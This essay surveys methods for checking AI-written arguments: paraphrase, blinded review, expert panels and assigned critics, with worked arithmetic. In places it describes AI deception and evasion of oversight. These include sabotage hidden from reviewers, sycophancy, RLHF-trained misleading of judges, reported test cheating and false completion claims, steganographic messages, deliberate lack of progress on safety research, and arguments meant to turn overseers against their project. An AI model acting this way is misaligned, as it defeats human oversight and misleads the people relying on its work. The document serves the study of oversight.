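# Checking AI-written philosophy and technical work by paraphrase, blinded review and expert panels

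## How to check an AI's argument without taking its word

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write philosophical arguments, mathematical proofs and whole research papers, but someone has to decide whether the work is sound. That is hard when the readers know less about the subject than the system seems to, and harder when they cannot assume that the system was built to get the answer right. One set of methods helps readers judge the text on its content rather than its author. A second person or system rewrites the text, the judges do not learn who or what wrote it, and several specialists read it, some of them assigned to find faults.

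People already do much of this with one another's work, but they also rely on what they know about the author. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can consider the professors' reputations and the peer review behind the book, and most readers do some of both. Colleagues often have good evidence that a human researcher is mostly trying to do good work. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so readers have to rely more on the text.

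### Testimony and argument

A person who believes something because someone else said so believes it on testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the word covers anything one person tells another, not only statements made in court. A reader can instead believe something because they have followed the reasons on the page.

An AI might argue that hermit crabs probably feel pain, so the law should protect them. Its first premise is that crabs put up with a stronger electric shock before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. Its second is that an animal that trades off a harm against something else it wants probably feels the harm. A reader can assess the second premise by trying to think of animals or machines that make such trade-offs and plainly feel nothing. The reader can't work out by thinking how crabs react to shocks,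 and has only the AI's word for the first premise until someone finds the experiment.

Philosophers disagree about when to believe testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Their opponents hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless something indicates that the claim is false or unlikely to be true. The two views probably lead to similar conclusions about an AI seriously suspected of misleading people, because that suspicion is already enough to rule out believing it by default.

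The same debate raises two problems with vouching for an AI. First, reliability varies by subject. A friend who is right about her own taste in music may be a poor guide to politics, and an AI's good record in arithmetic isn't enough reason to believe what it says about ethics. Second, vouching can be circular. If Bill confirms what Alice said and Carly confirms what Bill said, somebody still has to check the facts, and a second AI that confirms the first one's citation from memory adds little evidence.

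Loi (2026) similarly argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that an author's identity adds nothing when readers can inspect a claim directly, as with a proof, but is evidence when they cannot. For example, an environmental group that concedes a benefit of nuclear power gives listeners evidence that the same statement from an expected supporter would not. Hiding the author from reviewers therefore removes evidence about every claim they cannot inspect. Reviewers can make up for this by checking factual premises and citations against outside sources.

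Most AI-written texts mix claims that readers must take on trust with arguments they can check for themselves. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people take an AI's date for the Battle of Hastings as testimony, but engage with its arguments on their merits and push back where they disagree. The paper describes these as responses to different outputs, but in an essay one sentence can contain both kinds of claim. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts two failures that the developers of Nexus, an AI system that searches for machine-checkable proofs, reported finding in its proof sketches. Some sketches cited literature that does not exist, and others put the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma that restated the goal. Sketches of the second kind have the form of an argument, but a reader who accepts the lemma is taking the AI's word.

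A reader who has confirmed every sentence in an argument still needs to check what it leaves out. A speaker can mislead by choosing what to mention, which is one reason some philosophers in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey hold testimony to a stricter standard than eyesight. Selective reporting means stating only true things but omitting those that would change the reader's mind. For example, if three later experiments had failed to find the crab effect, an argument citing only the first experiment would be misleading even though it contained no false statement.

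Some philosophers think that judging a text by its content alone ignores useful evidence. Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), holds that knowing an expert human wrote a text is evidence that it deserves attention, even if an AI could have produced the same words. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he is concerned with readers who have little time and must choose what to read and how closely to check it. Dale E. Miller replied in the comments that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of worth that human authorship then matters much less. A panel that has already agreed to read a text must still decide how closely to check it, and reviewers of an anonymous text would do well to check it as if its least reliable possible author had written it.

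### Three ways for an argument to go wrong

A check that catches one kind of fault can miss another. Carlsmith compares an AI to an employee whose work is reviewed. The employee may make mistakes unrelated to the review, may be trying to get a good review, or may want the company to fail.

An honest error is a mistake that the AI did not intend and that training did not select for. In the crab argument, the AI might name the wrong species or reverse the result. Nothing steers such errors towards places reviewers don't check, so ordinary careful checking may catch them.

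An approval-selected error survives because training or selection favoured whatever reviewers approve, and no one has to intend it. Suppose a developer has an AI write fifty versions of the crab argument and keeps the ones that reviewers rate highest. This removes versions with mistakes the reviewers notice but keeps those with mistakes they miss, and favours mistakes that make the argument look cleaner. If the reviewers like a crisp behavioural test for pain and never ask whether a simple reflex would pass it, many of the remaining versions will rely on a test that a reflex could pass, and the same reviewers will learn very little from a second reading. Carlsmith's closest term is sycophancy, meaning output that plays to the biases and flaws of the evaluation process.

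Manipulation is text chosen to lead readers to a conclusion by means other than good reasons, including omission. It is the hardest case to check because the fault may be wherever reviewers are least likely to find it. Carlsmith notes that deliberate sabotage can be designed to stay hidden long after the review and across many situations, including tests. He also points out that human evaluation has a good record in physics and biology, but that these fields have not had to withstand much sabotage.

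His example of an alibi shows why the author's skill matters. A detective believes Bob's story partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented such a detailed story. If Bob were far cleverer, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Readers of philosophy also rely heavily on detail and consistency when they judge an argument.

What counts as manipulation is also not always clear, and deciding is itself a philosophical problem. A vivid description of an injured crab might help a reader see what is at stake, or it might persuade the reader even though the argument is missing a premise. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that even fairly minimal safety will require superintelligent AIs to extend the human concept of manipulation, in ways people would endorse, to cases that people cannot understand.

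### Why philosophy is harder to check than code

In conceptual work, such as philosophy or strategy, no experiment or formal proof settles the answer, so people must rely on argument. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) give two marks of a conceptual question: nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for reaching it, and people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. For Carlsmith, the label depends on how people can check the work, not on how much thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual work in this sense because physicists could test it.

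Code and formal proofs allow firmer checks. A programmer can run a program against tests, and a mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every line and accept or reject the proof. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that such exact tests exist only where someone has fixed the rules beforehand: in games, formal mathematics, programs with a compiler and tests, and physical systems with a trusted simulator.

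Even in those fields, Lean checks only the statement it receives. Whether that statement matches the original claim needs a separate check, as *Turing Agent* (2026) explains. One tool for this, BEq+, compares a candidate statement with a reference version by trying to prove each from the other, but a failed attempt may only mean that the search was too limited. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) raises the same problem for specifications in general, which may be wrong. It adds that formalizing an informal proof often takes more effort than writing the informal one.

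In philosophy, nearly all of the checking has to be done without software. For example, a compiler can't check whether "trades off a harm against something it wants" is a good test for pain, because that depends on how well the formula fits the idea of pain.

Judges who have no exact way to check an answer can end up taking the author's word for it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies the written reasoning of AI judges and critics on programming problems and on ARC puzzles, which give worked examples of a hidden rule. An invented rule was hard to make plausible against several worked examples, but a reviewer who was not running the code could easily find an invented account of what a program does plausible. On the programming problems, with some combinations of models, 92 to 100 percent of wrong acceptances came from shortcuts, most often a judge restating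 the author's claims as if that verified them. A philosophical argument has neither worked examples with known answers nor code to run, so judges should be at least as prone to restating its claims, though this is an inference from programming and puzzles.

Cooper and colleagues argue that people can often judge a conceptual argument without settling the question it bears on. One of their examples is a proposed counterexample to the claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. It runs: "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three expert raters gave that objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critic locates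 the "ought" in the second premise, which covers all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, including her moral ones. That objection scored 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, gave the first objection 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

So experts can agree strongly on a single step, but whether judging work is generally easier than producing it remains in dispute. Carlsmith thinks the human record in conceptual fields is weak compared with the sciences, because disagreement in those fields is so common and lasts so long, but grants that philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work. Ethics may be in a worse position than other conceptual fields, since Carlsmith finds it plausible that some ethical questions have no objectively correct answer, only an answer that fits how humans, or some humans, would extend their own concepts. A panel's agreement about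 the crabs could therefore reflect a shared habit of thought rather than an objectively correct answer.

### The procedure, step by step

The separate checks can form one sequence. Each step has its own target.

1. The AI writes the argument and lists its premises, inferences and sources separately. The aim is to keep a gap from disappearing into fluent prose, as when a lemma restates the goal.

2. A person or a different AI restates the text in new words, so that reviewers never see the original wording. This is the rewriting step, also called paraphrase. Its target is whatever the wording does apart from the reasons: a flattering tone, a loaded term such as "torture" for "shock", or a pattern meant to sway an AI reviewer, a language model that scores or criticises a text in place of a human referee. Schwitzgebel worries about presuppositions in an author's word choices that "slip gently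 into my brain". The rewriter has to keep every premise and inference, and must not quietly mend a weak one.

3. Someone checks the factual claims at source. For the crab argument that means finding the experiment, confirming that it exists and reports what the AI claimed, and searching for results that point the other way. If the text contains code or a formal proof, the checker runs it and compares the formal statement with the claim in plain language. This step guards against invented citations and misreported results, and the search for contrary results guards against some selective reporting.

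4. The organiser removes every sign of authorship. In blinded review the judges do not know who or what wrote the text, so neither admiration nor distrust of the author can colour the verdict. AI reviewers need the protection too. In a preregistered study that Loi reports, the model GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument a mean rating of 0.359 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and 0.639 when the prompt attributed the identical text to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.742 and 0.721 under the same two names. The effect was not uniform: GPT-4o stayed below the study's reference size for a shift on every pair tested. Rewriting comes before blinding because a missing name may not hide much. Cooper and colleagues rated critiques without seeing the source, and found it often obvious which ones a language model had written.

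5. Several specialists judge the same work, each alone at first. Such a group is an expert panel, or council. It guards against one person's blind spot, and separate judging keeps the most confident member from setting everyone's opinion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal expert assessment as evidence for use where data are incomplete. It includes Delphi studies, in which specialists answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. The marks of quality it lists are diverse expertise, transparent reasoning, and an explicit record of uncertainty and consensus. Diversity matters because panel members may have correlated errors, mistakes that several of them tend to make on the same items, and then extra members help less. When the raters in Cooper and colleagues' project disagreed widely, they discussed the case and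 could add a revised rating, but the original always stayed on file.

6. Critics attack the argument. In adversarial review a person or an AI has the assignment of finding faults and earns a reward for doing so. The target is deference, along with the omissions that nobody notices while reading sympathetically. A critic of the crab argument would look for the reflex objection and for the experiments that the AI left out. The reward should depend on faults that hold up, since critics can fail in both directions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI critics who endorsed wrong answers had mostly accepted the author's framing, and some who rejected correct programs had traced the code wrongly and built an objection on the mistake.

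7. The panel decides by a rule that it fixed before anyone read the text. The rule might require four of five members to accept the argument and no serious objection to stand unanswered. The purpose is to stop the panel from lowering the bar for a conclusion it likes, or for a text that has charmed it. A strict rule should raise the catch rate, the share of flawed works that the review correctly rejects or flags. It will usually raise the false alarm rate as well, the share of sound works that the review wrongly rejects or flags, and simple calculations can show how the two move together.

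These steps come from separate areas of research. Blinding is used in journal refereeing and in experiments on bias, and expert panels are used in risk assessment. Assigned critics come partly from AI safety research on debate, in which AIs argue a question before a judge. Paraphrasing comes from work on AI systems that might hide messages in their output. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole sequence on the same texts, so the steps' effects on one another have not been measured, including whether a paraphrase thorough enough to hide the author also blurs a distinction the argument depends on.

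## Whether good arguments are easier to recognise than to produce

The whole procedure depends on people being able to recognise a good argument that they couldn't have written. Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute, even if solving it took an hour. If philosophy is similar, a panel can judge work somewhat better than its members could produce; otherwise, it can check an AI's work only up to their own level.

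### A ladder of judges

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. The blogger's example is that it is easier to tell that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. On this basis, the blogger proposes that human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on them, and that developers adjust the AIs until they reason somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after, and each generation would improve only as far as its judges could still assess.

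Judges on this ladder grade how well an argument is made, whether or not they agree with it. A philosopher who thinks that crabs feel nothing should still give high marks to an argument for protecting them if it responds well to the objection that their reactions are only reflexes. Judges should mark an argument down for its conclusion only when the conclusion is bad enough to show that the reasoning went wrong, as with an argument that the Earth is flat.

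Bentham's Bulldog also points out that people already know things they cannot check, such as that stars go on existing after passing out of the visible universe. Philosophers have given up logical positivism, roughly the view that a statement means something only if observation or logic can settle it. Evolution did not select people for getting such questions right. Bentham's Bulldog infers that a general ability to reason can carry over to questions nobody can test, and expects at least as much from AIs deliberately trained to think clearly.

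Bentham's Bulldog has doubts about the ladder, though. Skill might not lead to any particular answer. The ideal Kantian, who evaluates acts by duties, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who evaluates them by total welfare. Judges could then reward skill for many generations without getting closer to the truth. At some level, judges might also stop being able to recognise work better than their own, although the blogger would find it a bit surprising if the pattern stopped abruptly. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60 percent or so chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, by the ladder or any other method.

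A commenter on Forethought's site asked why anyone should believe the premise, which they found "not at all obvious". The Parfit example supports the premise less than it seems to, because readers who recognise Parfit's quality today have had decades of replies, reviews and university courses to help them. A grader who has an afternoon to read a new AI-written argument has no such help. The example shows that a profession can come to recognise good work over a long time, but the ladder needs judges who can do it quickly.

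Mistakes can also pass up the ladder. If a neat but faulty style of argument appeals to the human judges, they will train AIs that favour it, and those AIs will teach it to the next generation. If each handover independently had a 90 percent chance of leaving the standard of judgement intact, the standard would survive ten handovers only about 35 percent of the time. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs as judges and trusting them where they agree. That would expose a mistake made by only one of them, but not one they all learned from the same graders or training text.

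### Choosing reasoners by their record

The same reader disputed the example of the stars, arguing that physicists are confident the stars still exist because a well-tested theory explains why the visible universe has an edge. Nobody developed that theory by thought alone. If the reader is right, people's success with uncheckable claims may rest on their success with checkable ones.

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a plan that relies on such a link. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising plan. Developers would build several extremely capable AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, another might prefer general principles, and another might value simple theories over a close fit with the data. Developers would test them in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting,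 where people can check the answers. They would then put the philosophical questions to whichever AIs did best and trust their answers.

This plan can work without anyone recognising a good philosophical argument, but only if the habits that succeed in forecasting also succeed in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that they may not. Good reasoning in testable fields may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics it may depend on starting from the right intuitions. An AI that values simplicity might do best on questions about chemistry and elections. But if the moral importance of a crab's pain depends on an intuition that isn't tested by those questions, the AI's record gives little reason to trust its judgement about crabs.

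Bentham's Bulldog replies that no other method seems likely to get much closer to the right answers. A commenter on the post disagreed, because people who know how philosophy differs from forecasting can try to adjust for the difference. The same commenter also suggested asking whether the AIs' rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right, and another comment proposed testing the AIs on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. Both suggestions are sensible, but they rely on the recognition premise again, since someone has to decide which rules are plausible and which answers are secure enough to test with.

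In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, Shulman said that even if AI gives good advice, society may need to do a lot of work on its ability to "trust, verify, and test" claims that the advice is honest.

### Checking the output and checking the process

Shulman's plan checks the process that produces an argument, while the ladder's judges check the argument itself. Carlsmith expects real evaluation to combine the two, relying more on the process when the output is harder for people to judge.

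How hard it is to recognise good work depends on the subject. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, reviewers only have to check whether a score improved, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In normal science they have to answer less exact questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data, but further experiments and mathematics can reveal their mistakes. Sciences with less of this help seem to have more trouble. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Conceptual work gets the least help from experiments and mathematics.

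The human record therefore best supports the recognition premise where experiments or calculations helped people recognise good arguments. In philosophy, disagreement about which work is good is milder than disagreement about answers, but Carlsmith thinks even the milder disagreement gives reason for pessimism.

Carlsmith also gives two reasons to be less worried about whether people can recognise good work. AIs that matched the best human experts would already be very useful, so judges need not recognise work far above the human level. And anyone who thinks human researchers could eventually solve a problem by themselves already assumes they would recognise the solution. He adds that this assumption covers only solutions written by people, whose good faith is easier to establish.

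Watching how an AI behaves on work that people can grade could give some evidence of its good faith. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not at level three. Researchers could train an AI on level one, test it on level two, and use the result to estimate how it will do on level three. They could also examine the AI's internal workings for signs of deception. The two kinds of check work best together, because the behavioural evidence would be worthless if the AI manipulated the tests. Level-two problems are harder to find in philosophy, where people agree on few answers to difficult questions.

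Carlsmith suggests testing human judges by writing a subtly bad philosophical argument, finding people who miss the flaw, and seeing whether some aid, such as a debate between two AIs, helps them find it. The researcher knows where the flaw is, so nobody has to settle the philosophical question first. But a researcher can plant only the sort of flaw that a person can think of. In a similar test in physics, researchers would keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties could use the AI to reproduce them. Carlsmith doubts that aids can always make up for ignorance. A large team of ordinary crowd workers would probably fail to evaluate new string theory, even with the work broken into small tasks and AIs debating it in front of them.

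### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

AIs may make other sorts of mistakes, according to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. A leading plan is to have AIs do more and more of this research, with each round ending in an estimate of whether the next AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage the work.

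The difficulty comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could write exact rules for spotting a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether the answer is right. It is much harder to judge what a test on one AI implies about a more capable one.

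Bowkis and colleagues cite the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through, as evidence that experts can share a bad judgement for a long time. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could test it. Safety researchers may not be able to test their judgements, because doing so might mean releasing a dangerous AI.

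Philosophy is fuzzy in this sense. Whether it is also hard to supervise depends on whether philosophers' judgements are wrong in consistent ways or merely uncertain.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find mistakes harder to spot in AI research than in human research. One is optimisation pressure. Training an AI on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. For example, if reviewers always check the statistics but rarely ask how the experimenter chose the cases, more of the remaining mistakes will be in the choice of cases.

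AIs may also make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an AI might save a test for hidden disloyalty in a file named scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to fix if the reviewer notices it.

Mistakes in AI research may be more closely correlated too, because copies of one AI share their training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI is safe, but all assume the same theory of why AIs behave as they do. Anyone who counts them as ten independent results will be overconfident, even if each paper's errors fall within the uncertainty it states. Ten arguments for a moral conclusion would have the same weakness if they all began from one intuition.

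The amount of research makes it harder to check. AIs can write papers faster than people can read them, and a reviewer with a hundred to approve in a week will be tempted to skim. A larger body of evidence can also contain more hidden connections between its parts.

Human readers may be unable to assess some arguments at all. An AI might use concepts that people don't have, or a rule of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers then couldn't find a mistake or rule one out.

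These five reasons are mostly predictions. The figures in the paper come from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. On these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Evaluators caught those cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Not all of the reasons count against the recognition premise. Arguments beyond human understanding would defeat it, but haste is a fault in how an organisation runs its reviews, and slower reviews would help.

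Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that careful selection and training of judges, structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, and adversarial review are likely to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited. Splitting a hard judgement into parts helps if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they can. In the crab argument, the citations are probably easier to judge than the whole, but the step from behaviour to feeling may be nearly as hard to judge alone as in the full argument.

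### How selection for approval weakens a review

Suppose an AI writes 100 arguments, of which 10 are sound. If reviewers pass 90 percent of the sound arguments and 5 percent of the unsound ones, they will pass on average 9 sound arguments and 4.5 unsound ones, so about 67 percent of what passes is sound.

Now suppose that selection for approval raises the pass rate for unsound arguments from 5 to 50 percent. The reviewers still pass 9 sound arguments, but they also pass 45 unsound ones, so only about 17 percent of the arguments they pass are sound (9 out of 54). The catch rate has fallen from 95 to 50 percent, but the false alarm rate is still 10 percent, so an organiser who looked only at how the reviewers treated sound work would notice no change.

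Before selection, passing review multiplies an argument's odds of being sound by 18, because reviewers pass sound arguments at 18 times the rate of unsound ones. That turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1, or 67 percent. After selection, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.8, which gives odds of 1 to 5. For the weaker review to reach 67 percent, about 53 of the 100 arguments would have to be sound before review. Extra reviewers would help only to the extent that they don't all miss the same things.

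This can happen even if the AI gets no cleverer. Suppose a developer can predict the reviewers' verdicts perfectly, has the AI write several versions of each unsound argument, and submits one that will pass, if there is one. If each version has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the argument has a 51 percent chance with 14 versions and a 92 percent chance with 50, the number in the earlier crab example. In practice, predictions are less accurate and versions have much in common, so the effect would usually be smaller. The developer would also get more sound arguments through, but even if all 10 passed alongside the 45 unsound ones, only 18 percent of the accepted arguments would be sound.

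Training an AI on philosophers' approval could have a similar effect. A natural way to improve an AI's philosophy, and the ladder's starting point, is to have it write arguments and reward the ones that professional philosophers rate highly. This rewards whatever persuades philosophers, which is often sound reasoning but might also be a confident tone or the omission of an objection.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted an AI's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually trains an AI to score well with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training made the AIs' work barely more correct, but people accepted more of the wrong work. The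 share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. For wrong programs, where training used two simple tests in place of human ratings, the share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received no passage. The AI therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer AI, among other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They reran only one of the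 three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long article either. The original percentages are still poor evidence about ordinary training, because the AI usually lacked the information it needed.

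However, philosophy may be more like the faulty version, because a philosopher grading an argument about crab pain can read the argument but has no passage containing the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts and again left out the passage, but kept the newer AI, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as it had in the original set-up. So approval improved the AI's accuracy when both it and its grader had the evidence, but had little effect when they didn't. This fits Carlsmith's view that checkable work is easier to evaluate, though one reading task is weak evidence about philosophy.

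### Training for truth-seeking

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) considers the objection that grading arguments may be only slightly easier than producing them. His example is a disagreement between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how fast AI would take off. People who followed it in 2021 were confused about who was right. An AI's arguments might seem as reasonable as theirs and leave readers just as unsure.

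Clymer proposes grading AIs on how they form beliefs, rather than on whether graders like their conclusions. Graders would assess whether an AI responds well to new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no preconceptions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They would train several AIs under slightly different conditions and have them research and debate important questions together. To check the method, developers could withhold all data from after 2020 and see whether the AIs forecast later events better than people, or discover results that researchers published later.

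Using graders who have no opinion on a question should reduce one form of approval-selected error, in which an AI learns to repeat its graders' opinions. But an AI could also learn to appear to weigh the evidence carefully, and that might impress graders as much as a conclusion they liked. People with no opinion on a question also often know little about it, so they are less likely to notice what an argument leaves out.

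Clymer finds it plausible that AIs will be extremely sycophantic by default, and thinks the method works only for AIs that mostly do their work in earnest. An AI that aimed to maximise approval might seem to seek the truth in training, then do so less and less as the answers people approved of diverged from the true ones. He also notes that graders can bring in their politics without meaning to. For example, a conservative with no particular view on the minimum wage might still favour answers that keep the government small. His standard for success is only that the AIs reach better conclusions than people would have reached otherwise.

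The method also depends on good habits on easy questions carrying over to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly without some way to grade the hard questions. Withheld results help in the sciences, where researchers have since found answers to some hard questions and can use them for comparison, but philosophers have fewer settled answers to withhold.

A commenter on Clymer's post argued that the AI work to worry about is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. The commenter said that in mathematics and unusual algorithms, finding and fixing an AI's mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch. This is one person's impression of early 2025 models, but it concerns fields where checking should be comparatively easy. Clymer replied that AIs trained in his way would find such mistakes insofar as humans can identify them, but this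 does not address mistakes that all the graders miss.

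## What rewriting, blinding and panels can do in principle

If every grader misses a mistake, more readings of the same kind won't catch it. Rewriting, blinding and panels change what readers see or who they are, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each can help. Most of the inputs are round numbers rather than measurements, so the comparisons matter more than the exact results.

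### What a rewrite erases

Suppose an AI writes an argument of 50 sentences, and each sentence can be phrased in 16 ways that mean the same to a human reader. Picking one of 16 phrasings takes four yes-or-no choices, or four bits, so picking the wording of the whole text takes 200 bits. That gives the AI about 10^60 versions of the same argument to choose from. It could use that freedom to hide a message for another AI, or to pick the version that readers find most convincing.

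A rewriter who keeps only the meaning of each sentence and chooses new words independently of the old ones erases all 200 bits. If the rewriter leaves ten sentences unchanged, up to 40 bits remain. A copy of the original AI would be a poor rewriter, because it might prefer the same persuasive phrasing and put much of it back.

A faithful rewrite preserves any information carried by the choice of content. Suppose 40 true considerations bear on the question and the text has room for ten. There are about 848 million ways to choose the ten, so the choice can carry about 30 bits. All 30 survive, because the rewriter keeps those ten and adds none. The order of the ten can carry another 22 bits, which also survive unless the rewriter shuffles them.

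Thirty bits, though far fewer than 200, are enough to mislead someone. If 20 of the considerations favour the conclusion and 20 count against it, a random choice of ten would contain only favourable ones about once in 4,600 tries, but an AI can pick only favourable ones every time. Every sentence would be true, and readers of the rewritten text would have no sign that anything was missing.

In the discussion of *Some thoughts on protecting against LLM steganography*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, similarly distinguishes steganography, which means hiding a message in an innocent-looking text, from "subtle strategic bias". His example of strategic bias is an AI that deliberately makes no progress on the safety research it has been asked to do. Its written reasoning is a series of sensible but fruitless ideas, and still would be after paraphrasing. He thinks paraphrasing helps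 against hidden messages, and may even solve that problem, but does nothing about strategic bias. In earlier experiments, language models hid some information in their wording, and paraphrasing removed much of it.

Ruthenis, who started the discussion, expected paraphrasing to achieve almost nothing against more capable AIs, because an AI with an ingrained aim doesn't need a message to remind it of that aim and can pursue it through the ordinary content of what it writes. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would still find it hard to work out a long secret plan if someone reworded every step, and Ruthenis accepted this. Kokotajlo's point matters more for an AI's working notes, which the AI reads as it goes along, than for a finished essay, where the AI can leave out an objection without writing down a secret plan.

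Wording and content are also harder to separate than the calculation assumes. A rewriter could take "the shock probably hurts the crab" and "the shock may hurt the crab" for two wordings of one claim, but swapping them changes the argument. When a sentence has two possible meanings, the rewriter has to pick one. This can be useful if two people rewrite the text separately. If one writes that the crab "reacts to injury" and the other that it "feels pain", reviewers can see that the original was ambiguous and ask which meaning the argument depends on.

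### How much a reader can safely take in

If content can still mislead after it has been paraphrased, one response is to show each reader less of it. Paul Christiano considers this in *Universality and security amplification*. Besides wrong verdicts, he worries about "attacks", by which he means a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the people they are supposed to be helping, such as a clever argument that convinces him to sabotage a shared project.

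Christiano's plan for supervising very capable AIs has many copies of a careful overseer split a hard question into pieces and answer each one. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders explains that the plan seems to need a "low-bandwidth overseer", who sees only inputs from a limited set. If the set is small enough, people can check beforehand that no input in it works as an attack.

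Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He was not sure at what point between those numbers attacks would start to appear. Picking one item from 10^8 takes about 27 bits, and picking one from 10^30 takes about 100. Saunders converts this range of bits into 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

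The lower figure is based partly on how much testing people could do. One person writing a query every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. Christiano suspected that testers who looked for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. That would make a search equivalent to 100 million random queries feasible. He gives no similar calculation for the upper figure.

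An essay is far above this range. Saunders's conversion gives roughly 2.6 bits a word, so a 5,000-word essay contains about 13,000 bits, nearly 500 times the lower figure and 130 times the upper one. A 100-word abstract contains about 260 bits. Even if none of the original wording survives, there are more ways to choose ten considerations from 40 than Christiano's 100 million possibilities.

These comparisons are rough. Christiano measures a query's complexity by how many random queries someone would have to draw before getting it, so a long text of a very common kind could count as simple. His numbers are also guesses about turning a careful, well-briefed researcher into a saboteur. Getting a reader to accept one weak premise is surely easier, so the safe limit for ordinary misleading arguments is probably lower.

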